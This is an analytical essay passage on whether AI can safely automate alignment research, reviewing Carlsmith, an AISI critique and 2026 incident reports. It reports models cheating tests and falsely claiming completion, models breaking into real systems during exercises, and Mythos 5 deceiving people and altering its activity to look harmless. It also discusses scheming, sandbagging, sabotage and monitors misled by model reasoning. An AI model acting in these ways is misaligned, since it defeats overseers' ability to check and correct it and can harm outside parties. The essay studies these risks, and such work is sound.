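Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against that last step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as an oversight method. The researchers consider a plan inspired partly by Carlsmith's essay, in which each generation of AI agents works with humans to study the next and produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, and they help assess their successors.

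They grant that the first agents are not scheming, but argue that the plan could still end in catastrophe because the research could look convincing and contain errors nobody notices. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, few people could specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a picture.

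Deciding what an experiment shows about alignment is much harder. Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, then judge how much these reveal. Scientists have often judged evidence badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiment and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon it. Physics recovered because people could keep testing. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.

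Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AIs would be harder to catch:

- *Optimisation pressure*: training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.
- *Alien mistakes*: an AI may go wrong in ways a person wouldn't. It might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
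- *Correlated research*: agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots.
- *Volume*: a larger body of evidence can hide more complex dependencies between results, and reviewers may have to hurry.
- *Arguments humans can't follow*: a solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts that people don't have.

They point to early signs in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to become harder to catch as tasks get harder.

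A safety assessment can also go wrong when every study in it is sound, if the people combining the studies misjudge how they depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten share an assumption that would make them miss the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. Adding a hundred more studies with the same assumption would barely change this, while adding one study without it, with the same 30% chance of a miss, would lower it to about 3%.

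The experiments by Chen and colleagues show how easily such dependence arises. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code for cheating, and acted as auditor and judge in the audits of the small models. Benchmarks scored by fixed rules gave some protection, but a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected several of the other checks at once.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current oversight methods can deal with this. Some of the smaller questions that debate and decomposition produce still require judgement, and existing methods can't recombine dependent probabilities well. Training on easier tasks has a different problem. For example, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results well may be little evidence that the AI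 can design better ones.

Yet the research they recommend is close to what Carlsmith proposes. They too want non-experts to use AI help on problems that experts can grade, and agents to attempt research that has already been completed but is missing from their training data. They add a test of whether AIs can forecast groups of correlated events, and an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. They disagree with Carlsmith largely about how much confidence good results would justify.

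### Carlsmith's replies

Some of these worries concern feedback that alignment researchers can never safely get. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay argued that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or later by the output of chips and electricity, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, whatever anyone does. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible and was one more reason to value capability restraint.

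In an appendix to the essay, Carlsmith answers the more general claim that experiments can't solve alignment. He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could, but he denies that this makes prediction impossible. In his example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab them. That is a fair point about evidence in general, but confidence in Bob also draws on long experience of what people do with knives, and developers have no such experience with superintelligences.

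Carlsmith also considers the objection that new abilities bring new problems, so studying weaker AIs won't be enough. He replies that researchers will be able to study the stronger systems too, provided these can't take over as soon as they exist. Another worry is that developers who keep adjusting an AI until a test finds nothing wrong will only hide the problem. Carlsmith answers that this depends on how they use the test. Training an AI against a lie detector teaches it to pass the detector, but the AI is under much less pressure to beat a detector used only as a check after training.

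Others say that aligning a superintelligence takes a very deep understanding of minds and values, which experiments can't supply. Carlsmith agrees that deep understanding is needed, but he thinks much of it could come from theories that make testable predictions, as in physics. He asks how much uncheckable conceptual research it took to build rockets or nuclear reactors. He adds that humans may not need this understanding themselves, since AIs could build the superintelligence. That last reply makes his argument depend even more on whether people can tell which AIs to trust.

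All these answers are stronger for an alignment MVP than for a superintelligence, because an MVP is far less powerful. Carlsmith notes that developers may not have to rely on an MVP's good motives if it has no way to do catastrophic harm. People might survive a mistaken assessment at that stage and learn from it, which weakens the claim that alignment research can't correct its errors. But Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of assessments that ends with superintelligence, and somewhere along it developers would have to rely on an AI they could no longer contain.

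Carlsmith anticipated much of their case. His account of sycophancy covers work that exploits reviewers' biases, and he stressed that there may be no second chance if a safety case is flawed. He also recognised that combining diverse evidence into a judgement of risk is partly conceptual work. He says much less about the risk of the same few models producing most of that evidence. His plan would worsen this problem because it depends on a huge amount of automated research, and more studies help little if they share a mistake.

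Carlsmith also gives no standard for deciding when the improved methods are good enough to trust with conceptual research. Another commenter noted that when an AI points out a gap in an analysis, a person can usually check that the gap is real, but when the AI finds no gaps, the person can't verify that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that if the AI isn't scheming, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from AIs in other fields, which companies will have reasons to solve. His proposed experiments with planted mistakes could measure how often an AI misses a known gap. A developer would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable when the unchecked work is a safety case for a more powerful system.

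## Scheming, limited time and the work left to human researchers

So far, Carlsmith has argued for automating alignment research on the assumption that the AIs doing it aren't scheming. Without that assumption, people have a harder job checking the research. He compares this to reviewing an employee's work. Ordinary standards are enough if the manager is worried about honest mistakes or an employee angling for a good performance review, but they need to be much stricter if the manager suspects that the employee wants the company to fail.

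Sabotage is harder to catch than reward-hacking because a saboteur can plan around the checks. An AI that only wants a high score will tend to take an easy chance to cheat, so developers can expose it by offering one. A schemer may pass up the chance, accept the lower score and keep its sabotage hidden long after the task is over.

Strict checks also don't help much if the AI deliberately does worse work than it could, which alignment researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers who can recognise excellent research may then only ever receive mediocre research. How much this matters depends on whether developers can get an AI's full effort wherever they can check its work, which is roughly what Carlsmith calls the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis.

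Scheming also weakens the reassurance Carlsmith took from other sciences. He expected companies to solve many evaluation problems for commercial reasons, but a scheming AI could do honest work in biology and still sabotage alignment research. Physicists and biologists have a good record of catching errors, but they have rarely had to deal with colleagues trying to mislead the whole field. In a footnote, Carlsmith asks whether Einstein, or a team of Einsteins, could have convinced other physicists of false theories if they had been watching for deception. He leaves the question open but thinks experiments and formal methods give a saboteur much less room to mislead than verbal argument does.

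### Three ways to proceed

Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research safely despite this danger, and developers could combine them:

- The first AIs able to do the research may not be schemers.
- They may be schemers by default, but developers detect or prevent it.
- Developers may get safe, high-quality research even from AIs that are scheming.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first capable AIs won't scheme, at least if they arrive soon, because they would then probably resemble the models of 2025. He thought it "quite unlikely" that those models were scheming. Researchers had provoked similar behaviour in experiments, but the settings were artificial and the models were pursuing fairly benign goals. A schemer also has to understand its own situation, make plans and have long-term goals, and alignment research may not require all of that. The field can have a long-term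 goal while each AI works on a small task with a near-term one.

Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, suspect that doing serious science will turn AIs into schemers. On this view, original research requires a mind to keep asking what it is trying to do, and an AI that asks this may find that it wants something its makers don't. Carlsmith doesn't examine the argument in depth, but he notes that it implies strong predictions about what science non-scheming AIs can do. AI has since proved open conjectures in mathematics, which counts against the view if those models weren't scheming. Its defenders could answer that proving a given statement takes less of this reflection than deciding what to study.

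Carlsmith thinks that if AIs scheme by default, there are tractable ways to study how to detect and prevent scheming, and that AIs much less capable than an alignment MVP could help.

Carlsmith is much more wary of using AIs that are scheming. He writes that the idea "should scare us" and that developers who see themselves heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as capability restraint. If they went ahead, they would need checks that withstand sabotage, ways to get the AI's full effort, and limits that leave it no other way to do catastrophic harm. They should use scheming AIs only temporarily, to get enough research done to rule out scheming in later systems.

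This last option also works better for some kinds of research than others. When people can't trust evidence about an AI's motives, they have to rely on examining its work. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about empirical and formally checkable research than about conceptual research, which people find hardest to judge even without scheming.

### What the intrusions of 2026 revealed

Carlsmith made his judgement about scheming in April 2025. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which later Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the exercise instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

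Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between AIs and no goal beyond the exercise, though it had assessed only three in depth.

The models in these cases weren't scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because they weren't deceiving their developers to gain power. The cases are therefore compatible with his judgement of the 2025 models, but they do little to confirm it, since a capable schemer would have reason to avoid detection.

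They also showed that an AI can mislead its overseers without scheming. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When its researchers replayed the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and held back only when the evidence was unambiguous.

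The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. This is a serious problem for any plan in which AIs review each other's research, because a reviewer may accept a bad justification even when the author isn't trying to deceive it.

The finding of no concealment doesn't hold for Mythos 5 in general. In a separate case in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times on several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to deceive real people and, when someone challenged it, altered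 its earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI found no resulting harm and couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Nobody had told the agent to deceive, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. This falls short of scheming for power, but a research agent that hid what it had done just to finish an assignment would damage the evidence people rely on, much as a scheming agent would.

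In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explained the lower rate.

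### The case for human progress first

Some critics think people shouldn't rely on AI for alignment research until they have made much more progress themselves. In 2024, Connor Leahy and colleagues wrote that using each AI to help align the next has "an ordering error", because people must achieve alignment before they can use AIs for this safely and effectively. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they complain that the plan at some point assumes alignment has been solved, without anyone explaining how.

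As of 2024, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held the stronger view that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. Carlsmith says they recommended the same course in their 2025 book, but adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research.

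Yudkowsky also argues that alignment research would require AIs to think about especially dangerous subjects, such as human psychology and computer security. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reason to use AI for narrower science. But frontier models already learn about these subjects from internet text, and he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

The human-first view assumes that no AI can be both useful enough to matter and safe enough to use until people have made radical progress on alignment, whereas Carlsmith's view assumes that some AIs can be, because people can check much of their work and limit what else they can do. The automated research at Anthropic supports him where the work is narrow and checkable, since agents that sometimes cheated still found methods that passed tests hidden from them. It provides much less support for trusting AIs with conceptual research or trusting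 AIs that people could no longer contain, and the objection from Leahy and colleagues remains strong in both cases.

Waiting for smarter humans would also take a long time. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced people would need to do the research. Whole brain emulation, or reproducing a person's brain in a computer, could yield much faster researchers. But he thinks the technology is quite far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Enhanced humans might also seek power for themselves.

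### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's premise is easiest to defend for AIs in what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". These AIs are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, but they can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help improve those precautions.

If the world can manage only a limited delay, there is a case for using it inside the zone, where AIs can do a great deal of safety work with the extra time. A pause before the zone mostly adds time for slow human work, and a pause after it leaves people living with AIs that could overpower them.

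Carlsmith doubts that the budget is limited in this way. Restraint could get easier with practice, as governments and companies build the institutions for it, so pausing early might make a later pause more likely. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race to the edge of disaster and brake at the last moment. The zone is itself dangerous, because human precautions may be all that keeps the AIs there from being able to overpower humanity, and because developers could use those AIs to advance capabilities very quickly.

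The zone could also fail to help, in three ways:

- It may not exist, if AIs that can transform safety work can already overpower humanity.
- It may exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can make much use of it.
- It may last long enough, but people may fail to get the useful work out of the AIs.

Faster AI progress makes the second failure more likely. A developer that would have taken 12 months to cross the zone at its old pace would take 6 months at twice that pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic's recent improvement on well-specified tasks. Developers may also find it hard to tell when they have entered the zone, and could use up part of that time before changing course.

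### What researchers can do now

Even capable and trustworthy AIs won't solve the problem if people don't give them enough time and resources. Carlsmith writes that these practical failures grip him more directly than the ideas that alignment research is too hard to automate or that early AIs will sabotage it. He has no clever answer to them, only that people need to put in the work. For human researchers, his argument implies several jobs:

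- *Build and test evaluation methods*, especially for research that people can't check by experiment or proof.
- *Study scheming*, including how it might arise and how developers could detect or prevent it.
- *Supply expert data.* Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to judge more of it.
- *Do the task-specific engineering*, such as building tools and interfaces and adapting training to the work.
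- *Secure computing power, staff and time* for safety research, both before and after an alignment MVP exists.

Companies will do some of the engineering for commercial reasons. They have less reason to pay alignment experts to grade difficult conceptual arguments, so safety researchers would be unwise to assume that someone else will collect those grades.

Carlsmith doesn't say how researchers should divide their effort between doing alignment research and automating it, but refers readers to the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. He accepts that people might start automating too early and waste time on work that a slightly better model would have made much easier. For example, if a research tool takes 12 months to build with today's models but 3 months with models due in half a year, waiting would finish it 3 months sooner. Better models are less likely to speed up the collection of expert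 judgements, which is a reason to start collecting them early.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that talk of leaving the problem to AIs will make people complacent. He answers that human labour matters a great deal, especially in the lead-up to automation, and that people need detailed plans for a responsible handover.

Companies might also use the promise of AI for safety as an excuse to race ahead. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen, but thinks people should judge the idea separately from its misuse and find other ways to prevent that misuse. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't say how to stop a company from citing his argument while putting very little of its AI labour into safety.

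Bowkis and colleagues propose a more detailed programme for the first of these jobs. They want researchers to take the notes, code and meeting records of finished projects and measure how well agents can continue the work compared with people, which would require alignment teams to keep good records now. Bowkis and colleagues also want to vary how teams of humans and agents divide and review work, to find out which arrangements reproduce correct results.

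Another of their proposals addresses the volume of automated research. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a much larger body of work. Researchers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the larger body's conclusions from them alone. People would then have fewer studies to check and fewer hidden connections between studies to untangle. But the score wouldn't catch a mistake shared across the original research, because a faithful condensation would preserve it.

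Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside, so their programme covers only part of the work on Carlsmith's list. Carlsmith also gives more weight to practical resources, but their programme is more specific about how to test whether people and agents reach sound conclusions together.

### Why automated research still needs time

In his March 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research doesn't remove the need to slow down. Even if AIs do all the work, they need enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe. By then he worked at Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself.

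Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about international agreements. One difficulty with international agreements is that governments would struggle to verify that rival countries had stopped research on better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)), and one with a hundredth would take about 53 months. Automated research could shorten these times, and a pause that limited experiments could lengthen them.

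Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. This makes automation more important to his case, because a few years may be too short for human researchers working alone. He therefore wants a pause that lets researchers keep using capable models, with enough computing power to run them, and that includes a way to approve further development once it is safe enough.

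He also questions the assumption that rivals will always race. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and you may well prefer to wait. Under these assumptions, a credible sign that one side will wait can make the other side prefer to wait too. Such a sign doesn't help if one government thinks the risk is negligible.

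Carlsmith's main worries about restraint are that enforcing it internationally could concentrate power dangerously and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. Delay also prolongs other risks that safe superintelligence might reduce. Using rough figures for those risks, he estimates that another year of delay is justified if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that each year for at least a few years.

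Carlsmith supports serious work on restraining AI development but rejects the view that people worried about AI should drop technical research and campaign only for a ban. Technical work could help whether or not governments slow development, and its findings could strengthen the case for slowing down. He grants that campaigning for a ban would deserve more effort if people could be highly confident that humanity survives only with a ban lasting several decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.
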